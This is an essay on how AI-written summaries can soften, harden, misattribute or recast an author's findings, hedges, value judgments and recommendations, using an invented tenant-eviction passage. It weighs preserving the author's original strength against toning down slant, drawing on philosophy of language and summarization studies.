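# How AI summaries should treat an author's normative and descriptive claims

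## What a summary can do to a fact, a hedge, a judgment and a recommendation

Language models write summaries of news articles, research papers, policy reports and opinion pieces. Many of these texts argue for something, and their authors mix what they found with what they suspect, what they think is good or bad, and what they want done. A summary can alter each of these differently. Researchers call a summary faithful when it agrees with its source, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. This test works for plain facts but is harder to apply to judgments and recommendations, because people disagree about what a summarizer owes the author.

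A short invented passage contains all of these kinds of statement:

> In the trial, 62 of 100 tenants given legal advice kept their homes, compared with 45 of 100 without it. The advice may also have reduced arrears. Leaving tenants to face a court alone is unjust. The city should fund advice for every tenant facing eviction, unless the second trial fails.

The first two sentences are descriptive claims, which are about how things are, were or will be. The other two are normative claims, which are about what is good, bad, right or wrong, or what people should do. "Leaving tenants to face a court alone is unjust" is a value judgment, and "The city should fund advice" is a recommendation.

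### Fact, value and policy

Debate teachers make the same distinctions under other names. The textbook chapter *What Am I Going to Argue About?* sorts propositions by the kind of dispute they start. Propositions of fact concern what happened, is happening or will happen, so even a speculative prediction counts as descriptive. Propositions of value judge something by a standard, which the speaker has to supply. For example, someone who says that reality television sacrifices quality must explain what quality is. Propositions of policy call for action, usually with the word "should", which means that something ought to happen, not that it will.

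The chapter also explains how the three fit together. An advocate supports a policy with smaller claims of fact and value, such as that there is a problem, that present arrangements are to blame for it, and that the proposal is better. In the tenants passage, a trial result and a charge of injustice support a demand for money. Hume's Law, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", is a stricter version of the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* states that a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs evaluative content in its premises, even if the speaker leaves it unspoken. (Some philosophers dispute this, for reasons that come up below.) So if a summary keeps the trial and the recommendation but drops the sentence about injustice, readers have to find the missing premise themselves. Most would probably supply something like "it is good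 when people keep their homes", which is a decent premise but rests the case on outcomes alone and leaves out the author's complaint about fairness.

Real claims don't always fit neatly into these classes. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) sorted posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Two members of the team independently labelled the main claim of 100 posts as fact, value or policy. Their agreement was 0.450 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM judge, a language model used to score or label text, agreed with one of them at 0.454 and with the other at 0.683. Each post got a single label even if it contained several kinds of claim, which may explain part of the disagreement. Any count of how often summaries distort values compared with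 facts depends on labels like these, and careful readers will dispute some of them.

### What "may" and "should" have in common

A hedge is wording that limits how certain a claim is, such as "may", "suggests" or "in this sample". Ken Hyland's *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) defines hedges as the means by which writers withhold full commitment to the truth of a statement or avoid expressing that commitment categorically. Scientists write "X may cause Y" where "X causes Y" would overstate what anyone knows. The hedge is part of the information, so a summary that drops "may" from the sentence about arrears attributes to the author a claim about the evidence that the author did not make.

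A hedge is not itself normative, but authors can hedge normative claims as well as descriptive ones. "The advice may also have reduced arrears" is a hedged descriptive claim and contains no opinion on whether arrears matter. Hyland gives the example of a philosopher who writes "I believe" before accusing an argument about inequality of distorting a principle, presenting the accusation as one opinion open to challenge.

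"Should" also shows how far an author goes, but on a different scale. In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) split a simple speech act into a force and a content. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, but speakers normally use the first to predict and the second to order. Similarly, "the city will fund advice" and "the city should fund advice" describe the same act, but only the second is a recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* calls it a central tenet of the field that content can stay fixed while force varies. A check that compared only who does what to whom would therefore pass a summary with the wrong force.

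Force comes in degrees as well, and Searle and Vanderveken count degree of strength among its components. "The city could consider funding advice" is weaker than "the city should fund advice", which is weaker than "the city must fund advice". The strength of a claim is how firmly its author makes it, which means how certain a descriptive claim is and how binding or emphatic a normative one is. A writer's stance is the position she takes for or against a proposition, including how strongly she takes it. Certainty and bindingness can differ within one sentence. A writer can be tentative about a heavy duty, as in "Perhaps the city must pay", or confident about a very weak recommendation, as in "the city could certainly consider paying".

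The passage ends with a condition, "unless the second trial fails". Searle and Vanderveken distinguish a speech act that is performed only if a condition holds from one whose content is conditional, using bets as examples. If I bet you five dollars that if a candidate wins most of the electoral votes, that candidate will win the election, I have made a bet, and its outcome depends on whether the conditional is true. If I say "if Carter is the candidate, I bet you five dollars that the Republicans will win", nobody wins or loses anything unless Carter is the candidate. The tenants passage can be read either way. The author may be recommending now a policy that includes an exception for a failed trial. Or she may be withholding her recommendation until the second trial reports, so that if it fails, she has recommended nothing. On either reading, she did not tell the city to fund advice regardless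 of the trial's result.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Many philosophers think the line between descriptive and normative is not clean, and their best evidence is ordinary vocabulary. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams drew attention to words such as "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". Whether these words apply depends on the facts, but applying them also tends to give someone a reason to act. Philosophers call such concepts thick. Thin concepts, such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", express a verdict with little description.

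Hilary Putnam's favourite example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004) is the word "cruel". Someone who calls a child's teacher very cruel has already criticised him and doesn't need to add that he is a bad teacher. But a historian can also write that a monarch was exceptionally cruel as a plain description.

Defenders of a sharp line have two main replies. The first is that thick words are simply factual. R. M. Hare argued this for "rude" with a story in which a schoolboy hits a classmate who spat in his face, the teacher calls it rude, and the boy grins and agrees. Putnam answers that the boy may well think rudeness is bad and also think his classmate deserved it. The second reply is that a thick word can be split into a description and an attitude, so that "cruel" means "causes deep suffering" plus disapproval. Putnam objects that nobody can state the descriptive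 part without using "cruel" or a synonym. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel, and a person who corrupts a gifted youngster to stop him fulfilling his talent may be extremely cruel without causing obvious pain.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the judgment is part of what a thick word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers the position that it comes from how people use the word instead. "Lewd" is a difficult case for anyone who thinks the judgment is part of the meaning, because a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and refuse to condemn it. The disagreement matters less for summaries, because both sides accept that these words normally convey a judgment to readers. A summary that replaces one with a neutral near-synonym therefore changes what readers take away, whichever side is right.

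Thick words are harder to handle when nobody notices that they are thick. Chen and colleagues gave "Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers" as a model proposition of fact. Niklas Möller's *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009) places safety and risk among the thick concepts. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of PHIL-RISK, a European research project on the philosophy of risk, gives the same conclusion and adds that the evaluative side of "safe" does not threaten its objective side. That seems right. We can count crashes, but whether a car with fewer deaths and more broken wrists is "safer" depends on how much each harm matters, which counting can't settle.

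"Unjust", in the tenants passage, is another such word, since Putnam groups "just" with "brave". A summary that replaces it with "leaves tenants at a disadvantage" keeps the description but drops the verdict. Replacing it with "is wrong" preserves the verdict but doesn't show that it was based on fairness.

### Six errors

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the source and the summary so far, and the software picks one. This procedure doesn't require the model to mark which sentences are findings and which are opinions. The model selects some claims and leaves out others. It shortens the claims it keeps, and "may", "in the trial" or an "unless" clause is easy to cut because the sentence stays grammatical without it. It also rephrases them, using new verbs and adjectives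 that seldom match the originals exactly in strength. Selection, shortening and rephrasing can each alter a claim, and on the tenants passage they produce six distinct errors.

The simplest thing a summary can do to a claim is omit it. Every summary leaves things out, so a missing claim is an error only when what remains misrepresents the source. Leaving out arrears does little harm. But a summary that ends with "the city should fund advice for every tenant facing eviction" and doesn't mention the second trial misrepresents the author's recommendation, because it omits what she said would change her mind.

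A summary softens a claim by stating it less strongly than the paper does. It might change "leaving tenants to face a court alone is unjust" to "leaving tenants to face a court alone raises questions of fairness", or "the city should fund advice" to "the city could consider funding advice". Descriptive claims can be softened too, as when a result of 62 against 45 becomes "some tenants appeared to benefit".

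Hardening is the reverse. "The advice also reduced arrears" has lost its "may", and "The city must fund advice" is a hardened recommendation. A less obvious case is "legal advice keeps tenants in their homes", which is a generic (an unquantified statement about a whole category). It leaves out that 38 of the 100 tenants with advice lost their homes and that the result comes from one small trial. If each group had 100 tenants, the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point gap runs from roughly 3 to 31 percentage points, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. In later discussion, certainty distortion means a change, up or down, in how certain a claim sounds after a model rewrites it, and stance drift means a change in the direction or strength of a position as a text passes through a model.

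A summary can also turn a finding into a recommendation. "The trial shows that cities should fund legal advice" merges the first and last sentences, but the trial only counted who kept a home, and no trial could measure who ought to pay for lawyers. The merged sentence gives the author's opinion the authority of data and hides the premise about justice that she used to get from the finding to the recommendation.

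A summary can also do the opposite and turn a recommendation into a finding. "Funding advice for every tenant facing eviction keeps more families housed" sounds like a result, though nobody in the passage has tried advice for every tenant. "Every tenant facing eviction needs legal advice" is harder to catch, because "needs" can be read as either kind of claim. A reader knows she can reject a recommendation she disagrees with, but if it looks like a finding, she may think she has to dispute the evidence to reject it.

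Loss of attribution differs from the other five in that a model can cause it without changing a word. Attribution is wording that says whose claim it is, such as "the author argues that". The tenants passage has none and needs none, since its author is speaking for herself. But if a model copies "leaving tenants to face a court alone is unjust" into a summary without attribution, a reader may take it for the summarizer's own verdict, or for something everyone accepts. Williams imagines a school whose slang only members may use, with "Weeds" as the name of a building. An outsider cannot properly say "Robertson is at Weeds" in his own voice, but he can report that Smith said so, and can add that what Smith said is true. Williams thinks an observer can likewise report a community's thick concepts without sharing them, provided that he grasps their evaluative point. In the same way, a summarizer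 can write "the author calls this unjust" to report the judgment without endorsing it.

One alteration can fall under several of these headings. Cutting "unless the second trial fails" is an omission that also hardens the recommendation. More fundamentally, people disagree about whether all six are errors. One reader may think that changing "is unjust" to "raises questions of fairness" distorts the claim, while another thinks a neutral summary should make that change. There are three competing views. The first is that a summary should keep the author's judgments and recommendations at their original strength, including words like "unjust" and "should". The second is that it should tone down slant and emotion and give readers the substance in neutral language. The third is that it should explicitly attribute judgments and recommendations to the author, so that readers learn what she thinks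 without taking it as the summarizer's opinion.

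## The view that a summary should keep the author's position at its original strength

The case for this view starts from how people use summaries. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, says a summary can help people find a text, prepare them to read it, remind them of it afterwards, or take its place. If a summary misstates the author's position, people who go on to read the text will soon find out, but those who read only the summary will keep attributing to the author a position she doesn't hold.

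People often seem to stop at the summary, at least in web search. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults and found that 58% made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI-written summary. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked a standard result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one, so most searches ended without such a click either way. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, since Google may show them mostly for questions that people can settle without clicking. They also tend to combine several pages, whereas the tenants passage is one author's argument.

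Sparck Jones considers a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews, which they use in place of the reviews to decide what to buy. She concludes that each summary should convey the reviewer's attitude to the book. That seems plainly right, because if a reviewer called a book worthless and the summary mentions only "some reservations", a librarian may well buy it.

The author can also object when a summary strengthens her claim. If a model turns "the city should fund advice" into "the city must fund advice", a councillor who reads the summary may ask her to defend a duty she never asserted. She didn't agree to the change and probably doesn't know about it, because a chatbot writes a new summary for each person who asks. That also leaves her no published text to correct. The councillor can't spot the change either, since "must" is a normal word for an author to use.

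### When two wordings report the same commitment

A summary has to change the author's words, so keeping a position at its original strength must mean preserving something else. Philosophers have studied what has to stay the same in their work on indirect speech, which means reports such as "Galileo said that the earth moves". Galileo spoke Italian, so an English report can be correct without repeating his words. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, calls Galileo and the reporter "samesayers", meaning that the reporter's words have the same import when she speaks as Galileo's had when he spoke.

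Within English, too, a summary can repeat an author's words and misstate their meaning. Davidson imagines a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then explains that it is roundish and wrinkled, costs a dime, and is something he squeezes two or three of for breakfast. He evidently means an orange, and anyone who repeats his word misrepresents him. In a medical abstract, "significant" usually means that the result would be unlikely if there were no real effect. A summary for patients that copies the word will lead many of them to think the effect is large.

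Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, reject the assumption that a report is true only if the words after "said that" match the content of the original. People usually summarize when they report, so if Bill Clinton describes his economic programme at length, a journalist can truly write that Clinton says he'll cut taxes, even if no sentence in the speech means that. Matching the content isn't enough either. Someone who walks out of an awful philosophy talk and says sarcastically "That was, like, really good" has not said that the talk was good, and a reporter who writes that he did has reversed his verdict. Cappelen and Lepore conclude that a single utterance typically has indefinitely many correct reports, and that the audience partly determines which reports are correct.

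So the tenants passage has no single faithful summary. But Cappelen and Lepore offer no rule for telling correct reports from incorrect ones, and they accept some reports that are weaker than the original. If a man says "I slapped him hard in the face", they allow the report "he said he slapped him in the face". A critic could fairly ask why a summary may not also weaken "should fund" to "could consider funding".

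Abreu Zavaleta, in *Weak Speech Reports*, supplies part of the missing rule. Suppose Anna says "Bob and Carla passed the exam". It is true that Anna said that Carla passed, but false that she said that Carla passed or pandas are cute, even though that claim follows logically from her words. On his account, a true report of this kind has to follow from what the speaker said and must not raise possibilities that the speaker didn't raise. His rough test is to imagine the speaker protesting, "Wait a moment! I said that p, I didn't say anything about whether q." The report is probably false if the protest sounds reasonable and probably true if it sounds absurd.

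This rule distinguishes cutting words that add to a claim from cutting words that limit it. Dropping "hard" from "slapped him hard" leaves a claim that follows from the original. But dropping "may" from "may also have reduced arrears", or "unless the second trial fails" from the recommendation, leaves a claim that doesn't follow, so the summary falsely reports the author as saying more than she did.

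Softened summaries are harder to prove false. If the city should fund advice, then presumably it could consider doing so, and the author would sound absurd if she protested that she had said nothing about whether it could. By the test, the softened report is true. But Abreu Zavaleta notes that a true report can still mislead. Someone who asks whether Bob passed, and hears only that Anna said Carla did, will probably conclude that Anna said nothing about Bob. Similarly, a reader who learns that the author thinks the city "could consider" funding advice will assume that she recommends nothing stronger. Defenders of original strength can't call every softened summary false, but they can say that softening misleads readers about how much the author wants done, which may be what they most wanted to know.

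A summary can also turn a recommendation into a finding while keeping its strength. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe that helps to detect this error. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical. If the man bought pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can fix his list by erasing "bacon", but the shopper can't fix his mistake by editing his. Findings resemble the detective's list and recommendations resemble the shopper's. The recommendation "the city should fund advice" needs no correction if the city never funds advice, because the city has just ignored it. But the finding "funding advice for every tenant keeps more families housed" is wrong if the city pays and no more families stay housed.

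Two wordings report the same commitment if they are equally firm and either the same facts would refute them or the same acts would satisfy them. Value judgments fit this standard less well, because no comparable fact or act settles whether something is "unjust". For these, keeping the author's own word is safest, since near-synonyms tend to lose either the verdict or the reason for it.

### The source as the standard

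Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, apply a strict version of this standard to science. They compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts and looked for three kinds of broadening: turning a result about particular patients into a generic claim, moving a past-tense result into the present tense, and turning a description into advice. They did not assess whether the broader claims were true, and they grant that broad claims can be warranted and useful, since the public wants to know what results mean for them. But they hold that when a user asks only for a summary, any such broadening is a fault.

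Peters and Chin-Yee object to a summary adding a recommendation, even a true one, because the researchers may have deliberately held back from making one that their evidence didn't support. In one of their examples, researchers wrote that their findings had "immediate implications for government communicators" and called for renewed attention to how design affects behaviour. The summary by Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, included the advice that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". The advice may be good, but a reader of the summary will think that the researchers gave it and considered their evidence strong enough to do so.

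The damage can also add up across summaries. Suppose ten cautious papers discuss a treatment, and a model adds the same recommendation to its summary of each. Someone who reads all ten summaries will believe that ten research teams recommended the treatment, when none did. That reader would be seriously mistaken about the evidence, even if the treatment works.

Peters and Chin-Yee studied scientific texts, but the argument is at least as strong for opinion. A summarizer who broadens a scientific claim can sometimes defend the change by saying the new version is closer to the truth. That defense rarely works for changing "unjust" to "unfortunate", because a reader who asks what the author thinks wants her judgment, whether or not it is correct.

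### What the summary is for

Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, replies that we must decide what summaries are for before we can call a broadened claim an error. Abstracts are compressed and cautious by design, so almost any attempt to explain the findings will go beyond them. Researchers themselves go much further in their discussion sections, where they interpret and speculate, and Grawitch thinks readers expect some of this from a summary. In his view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely models keep to a text's wording but did not determine which departures are exaggerations and which are ordinary scientific inference.

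Sparck Jones had made a more radical version of the underlying point decades earlier. She dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion and argued that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing its purpose. Even a "basic" summary that just reflects its source depends on a hidden assumption, for example that its readers know as much about the subject as the source's readers do.

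Peters and Chin-Yee found that the models they tested also broadened claims when summarizing 100 full medical articles, which weakens Grawitch's complaint about abstracts. Expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians, did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. So a summary can be useful to doctors without broadening the results, though this may be harder for a lay audience.

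He is more convincing when he says that a change of wording need not change the commitment. In another of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, researchers reported that caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and a model wrote that it does not significantly increase them. A friend wondering whether to have another cup is unlikely to call that a misreport, but someone deciding how far the trial applies to patients unlike its participants might. Cappelen and Lepore's work suggests that both could be right, and a count based on verb tense can't capture the difference. One can accept the source as the standard without accepting every case that Peters and Chin-Yee count as a departure from it.

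Sparck Jones herself suggests a default for when the user gives no purpose. Because each text is a unique communication, she says, we would expect a summary to preserve its distinctive properties "unless countermanded". A user who types only "summarize this" has given no instruction to do otherwise. Grawitch could answer that readers' expectations are an implicit instruction to interpret, but he cites no evidence about what readers expect. Even readers who want help understanding what a study means may not want advice wrongly credited to the researchers.

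Defenders of this view accept that a stated purpose can change what an answer should include. If a nurse asks what a trial means for her patients, she wants more than a report, and a broader claim may be the right answer. If a councillor asks only about the trial results, the summary can leave out the sentence on injustice. But neither request changes what the author said. The nurse's answer may include a recommendation, as long as it isn't presented as the researchers' own.

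### Bad advice at full strength

Keeping a position at its original strength can also do harm. If an author writes that diabetics should throw away their insulin, or that a named landlord is a thief, a faithful summary repeats this just as strongly, possibly to people who would never have read the original.

The usual reply is that reporting a claim is not endorsing it, and Davidson's analysis explains why. He treats "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves", with "that" pointing to the second. The second utterance has to match Galileo's in content, but the reporter need not assert it. Someone can truly report that Jones asserted that Entebbe is equatorial without claiming anything about where Entebbe is. In the same way, someone who writes "the author says that diabetics should throw away their insulin" is not recommending that they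 do so.

Softening a claim could easily make matters worse. "The author questions the routine use of insulin" sounds like a respectable medical opinion and hides the best evidence that this author is not worth listening to. The landlord is also better off reading that someone called him a thief than that someone "raised concerns about his conduct".

However, the reply depends entirely on the first of Davidson's two utterances, and many summaries contain nothing like "Galileo said that". A heading that names the article may tell the first reader that the summary is a report, but that reader can paste one sentence into an email without the heading. "Diabetics should throw away their insulin" is then simply advice, and the person who receives it can't tell that it began as a report. Anyone who defends original strength because reporting is not endorsing must therefore keep some attribution close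 to the claim, although how much is a separate dispute.

A false accusation can hurt the landlord even when the summary attributes it to the author. The summarizer can then decline the task, leave out the accusation and note the omission, or add that the accusation is unproven. All three options are compatible with the view, because none of them misleads the reader about what the author said.

### What it costs in length

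For the tenants passage, a summary that meets the standard might read:

> The author argues that leaving tenants to face court alone is unjust, and that the city should fund legal advice for every tenant facing eviction unless a second trial fails. In the first trial, 62 of 100 tenants who received advice kept their homes, compared with 45 of 100 who did not receive it.

This version is 46 words long and the original is 51, so it barely counts as a summary, even though it leaves out the sentence about arrears. "Legal advice keeps tenants in their homes, and the city should fund it" gets down to 13 words by replacing the trial result with a generic claim and dropping the charge of injustice, the condition and the author's view that every tenant facing eviction should get advice.

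The passage exaggerates the cost because it contains almost nothing to cut. A 3,000-word article usually has anecdotes, background and repetition that a summarizer can remove first, and "unless a second trial fails" takes up five words however long the source is. Where space is very tight, the rule about weak reports suggests what to sacrifice. Leaving out a whole claim usually yields a true report, as when someone says only that Anna said Carla passed, but leaving out a limit on a claim yields a false one. So whole claims should go before qualifiers:

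> The author says the city should fund legal advice for every tenant facing eviction, unless a second trial fails.

Those 19 words keep the recommendation intact but leave out the reasons. A reader who would have been moved by the charge of injustice, or put off by the size of the first trial, can't tell that the author mentioned either.

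## The view that a summary should tone down slant and emotion

People who want neutral summaries would not much mind if a summary of an article about evictions left out the author's charge that they were unjust. Many readers open such an article to learn what happened to the tenants, and they can judge the injustice for themselves. On this view, a summary should report the substance in calm language and leave out the author's attempts to steer readers' reactions.

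One argument for toning down slant and emotion is that calmer summaries might keep some people informed who would otherwise turn away from the news. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, audited the summaries that three web browsers produce for US political news. They cite earlier research which found that partisan news polarizes people and makes them more hostile to the other party, and that negative reporting lowers well-being and turns many people away from news and politics. This research gives a reason to expect calmer summaries to help, but the audit didn't test whether they do, because it measured only the texts and not their effects on readers.

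Toning down an author's language might also lead people who would otherwise dismiss her to consider her case. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this on ten opinion headlines, each with a one-line description, from MSNBC, a liberal US news channel. They had an OpenAI model rewrite the headlines in two ways. Replacing emotive words with milder synonyms had no detectable effect on 176 conservative readers. Reframing the whole headline raised conservatives' trust in it by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and liberals also trusted the new version slightly more. The effect is small, and the study tested headlines rather than summaries. But an author who wants to persuade her opponents could reasonably accept a calmer version if it reached more of them.

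A columnist's anger mostly reaches people who chose to read her, but a browser's summary button serves millions of people who didn't choose it for its politics. If a summary calls something "unjust" without attributing the word to the author, they could take it as the judgment of the company that runs the model. That company has a good reason to avoid taking sides, even when the author is right.

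### Neutral as calm wording

*NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) proposed the task of writing a single neutral summary from three reports of the same event, by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning US outlets. It divides slant into informational bias and lexical bias. Informational bias is a skewed choice of what to include, such as a speculative detail that changes the reader's impression. Lexical bias is loaded wording. In headlines about a shooting in Portland, for example, one outlet wrote "suspect" and "protester" where another wrote "gunman" and "victim".

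Merging three reports helps reduce informational bias because a summarizer can drop details that only one outlet mentions. Lee and colleagues taught models neutral wording using roundups by expert writers at AllSides, a website that shows left, centre and right coverage side by side.

They also used the roundups to score the results. The scoring program discards every word in the model's summary that also appears in the AllSides version, so "riot" does not count against a summary if the AllSides writer used it too. It keeps only the remaining words that a published word list rates as clearly pleasant or clearly unpleasant, then adds up the list's ratings of how emotionally arousing they are. A lower total counts as less framing bias. Annotators from outside the US saw 50 pairs of summaries and agreed with the score 80% of the time about which was more biased.

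The source articles averaged 10.40 on this scale. Summaries from an ordinary news summarizer averaged 3.32, and those from the best model trained on AllSides averaged 2.53. Some of the drop may be due to the summaries' shorter length, because the program adds up ratings without dividing by the number of words.

One of their examples shows problems that the score, which counts emotive words, can't detect. House Democrats had requested documents from people around President Trump. The left-leaning report mentioned possible obstruction of justice and corruption, while the right-leaning one called the Democrats "desperate to take down" Trump and an earlier inquiry a waste of taxpayers' money. The best model wrote that the House intelligence committee had requested documents from 81 people and entities close to Trump. This summary is calm, but it names the wrong committee. The left-leaning report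 says it was the Judiciary Committee. The summary also leaves out why the Democrats wanted the documents and why the right-leaning author objected.

Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found a "gold standard" of neutrality, and they advise presenting the neutral summary with a reference to the original source. Later work continued to use their data. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) still described it as the only available dataset for neutral summarization, so for years the field's working standard of neutrality was a set of summaries written by one website's writers.

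*Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) has a stricter idea of neutrality. It credits its model, NeutraSum, with using less emotional language and expressing "minimal subjective opinions". These are two different things, because an author can state an opinion without emotion. "The city should fund advice for every tenant facing eviction" contains no emotive words, so a score based on emotive vocabulary would probably not count it, but a summarizer that minimizes opinions would weaken or cut it.

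### Neutral as balance

In *AutoJourn*, Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026) present a system designed to produce summaries that are balanced as well as calm. The user picks a Reddit discussion, and a model extracts its main topics. For each topic, OpenAI's GPT-4o generates opinions that agree and disagree, each with a reason and a phrase describing what matters to the person who holds it. The system condenses these into an agreeing summary and a disagreeing summary, then merges the two. The merging prompt includes instructions to represent both sides equally, give evidence from each, and use "neutral, objective language".

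The agreeing and disagreeing summaries each leave out the other side's arguments, but can still present the case for their own. The merged summary includes both sides but removes the emotion. It also hides how many people hold each view. If forty people in a thread favour a policy and two oppose it, equal representation makes opinion look evenly split. And because GPT-4o generates the opinions, the summary may include an objection that nobody in the thread raised.

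The system can then expand the merged summary into a news article, flag sentences that a classifier rates as biased, and rewrite them. In an article about trade between the US and China, it changed "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics". But the two countries were in a trade conflict, so "contentious" was a fair description, and readers learn less from the rewritten sentence. Ghosh and colleagues report that rewriting reduced bias by up to 91.5%, as rated by the system's own classifier. That measure does not show whether a reader would find the new sentences fairer. For the merged summaries, they report only a fluency score from Grammarly, a writing tool.

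Balance suits a discussion among many people better than a text by one author. The tenants passage contains no opposing view, so a balanced summary would have to add one, perhaps by saying that critics worry about the cost. That may well be true of the wider debate, but a reader would wrongly believe that the author had discussed it.

### Improvement or failure

Xia and colleagues count it as a shift in the "desirable direction" when a browser's summary is less slanted or less angry than the article. In their discussion, however, they grant that framing, emphasis and tone convey how important and urgent events are, and that summaries without them reflect less of what the journalist intended. They also mention an argument that these features make a journalist's bias easier to see.

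That last argument is stronger than its brief mention suggests. Someone who reads that Democrats are "desperate to take down" the president can tell at once that the article is slanted. If a summary replaces the phrase but keeps the article's one-sided choice of facts, the informational bias remains and the reader no longer has the wording to warn them. Feroz and Kunst raise the related worry that the rewriting that made conservatives trust headlines more would presumably also make them trust false headlines more.

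Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, call a similar drift towards the middle "center-collapse" and treat it as a failure. They asked nine models for faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of 1,000 news articles. When a summary missed the requested slant, it was usually centrist. This only partly conflicts with the view that summaries should tone down slant. A model that writes a centrist summary when asked for a right-leaning one has not followed its instructions, but someone who clicks "summarize" has not asked for any slant. The remaining disagreement is about how models should handle slant by default.

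Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, argue that summaries should preserve a journalist's moral framing by default. In their main example, a reporter quoted campaign groups condemning a US climate plan in strong terms, and a neutral summary might reduce this to "The NGOs criticized the US plan". That is accurate, but readers will probably imagine something milder. The strong words were the groups' own, so their harshness is a fact about the event. Softening it makes the summary a worse account of what happened, even though neutral summaries are supposed to report events well. Liscio and colleagues also found that asking models to keep morally loaded words did not reduce the overall quality of the summaries.

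### Who decides what is neutral

Critics also object that neutrality itself depends on value judgments. When a court orders an eviction, one summary can say that a family lost its home and another that a landlord recovered his property. Both are true, and choosing between them means deciding whose situation matters more to the story.

The headline experiment has the same difficulty. The prompt that worked instructed the model to match "a conservative communication style", so it moved the text towards one audience rather than to a midpoint between two. One columnist called a White House order on civil rights law "a license to discriminate". In the reframed version, the order was "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turned her accusation into the opinion of unnamed people. One of the milder word swaps also changed the meaning by replacing "attack" with "criticism", although an executive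 order does more than criticize. When conservative raters compared the rewrites with the originals, they thought factual claims had changed in 24.0% of judgments for the word swaps and 38.1% for the reframed headlines.

The best reply is that a summary can be less slanted without being perfectly neutral. "Democrats requested documents" is clearly less slanted than "Democrats are desperate", and we don't need a theory of neutrality to see it. A summarizer could look for wording that people on both sides would accept as a description. For example, a tenant's lawyer and a landlord's lawyer could both accept "the court ordered the tenant to leave". This test settles many choices of wording, but it helps less in deciding which facts to include, and it fails when one side refuses to accept a well-established fact.

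Toning down can also affect political sides unequally. Xia and colleagues found that browsers neutralized praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them, though differences in how the articles expressed these positions may explain part of the gap. When Kennedy and colleagues asked nine models for slanted summaries, all nine produced recognizably left-leaning ones more often than right-leaning ones (88.8% versus 60.5% for GPT-5). A single model judged every summary, so the gap could come from the writing or the judging. Defenders of neutral summaries can fairly call such gaps defects to fix, such as by giving a model matched articles from both sides and checking that it softens them equally.

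That check would miss another kind of unfairness. A landlords' association can defend the present rules in an unemotional sentence, such as "The current system balances the interests of both parties", and a summarizer that looks for emotion will leave it unchanged. An author who thinks the system is unjust has to say so, and the summarizer will remove the word "unjust". Treating emotive language equally therefore favours whoever can make their case without it, often the side that is content with how things are.

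### News reports and avowed opinion

The most direct objection is that a neutral summary misdescribes an opinion piece. Xia and colleagues give an example of two browsers summarizing the same article. One wrote that the article "argues" that blaming Trump for something is misleading. The other wrote that it "discusses whether" he is responsible, then added that the article considers the criticism oversimplified. "Discusses whether" suggests that the author could be undecided, when she had already reached a conclusion.

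Defenders can answer by limiting the view to news reports. A reporter undertakes to tell readers what happened. If she adds a word like "desperate", she goes beyond that, and a summary can drop the word and still tell readers what happened. A columnist or book reviewer undertakes to give her judgment, so removing it would remove the main content. On this narrower view, a summary should tone down slant in news reports but keep the original strength of writing presented as opinion.

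This is the most defensible form of the view, but it is hard to apply. Publishers usually label their opinion pages, but the label can get lost when someone pastes an article into a chatbot. Some texts also don't match their label. For example, the right-leaning article about the document requests reads like a column, though Lee and colleagues collected it as a news report. Ordinary reports also quote people with strong opinions, as the climate story did. In the browser audit, 7.2% of the political articles consisted mainly of opinion or personal anecdote, and a reader would use the same button to summarize those as any other article.

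Defenders could also reply, like Grawitch, that whether to tone down slant and emotion depends on what the reader wants. A neutral account can be a good answer to "What happened in the eviction trial?" but a misleading response to "Summarize this article", particularly if the software labels it a summary of the article.

### The tenants passage in neutral language

Applied to the tenants passage, the view might produce this:

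> In a trial, 62 of 100 tenants given legal advice kept their homes, compared with 45 of 100 without it. The article raises questions of fairness in eviction cases and supports public funding for advice, depending on the outcome of a second trial.

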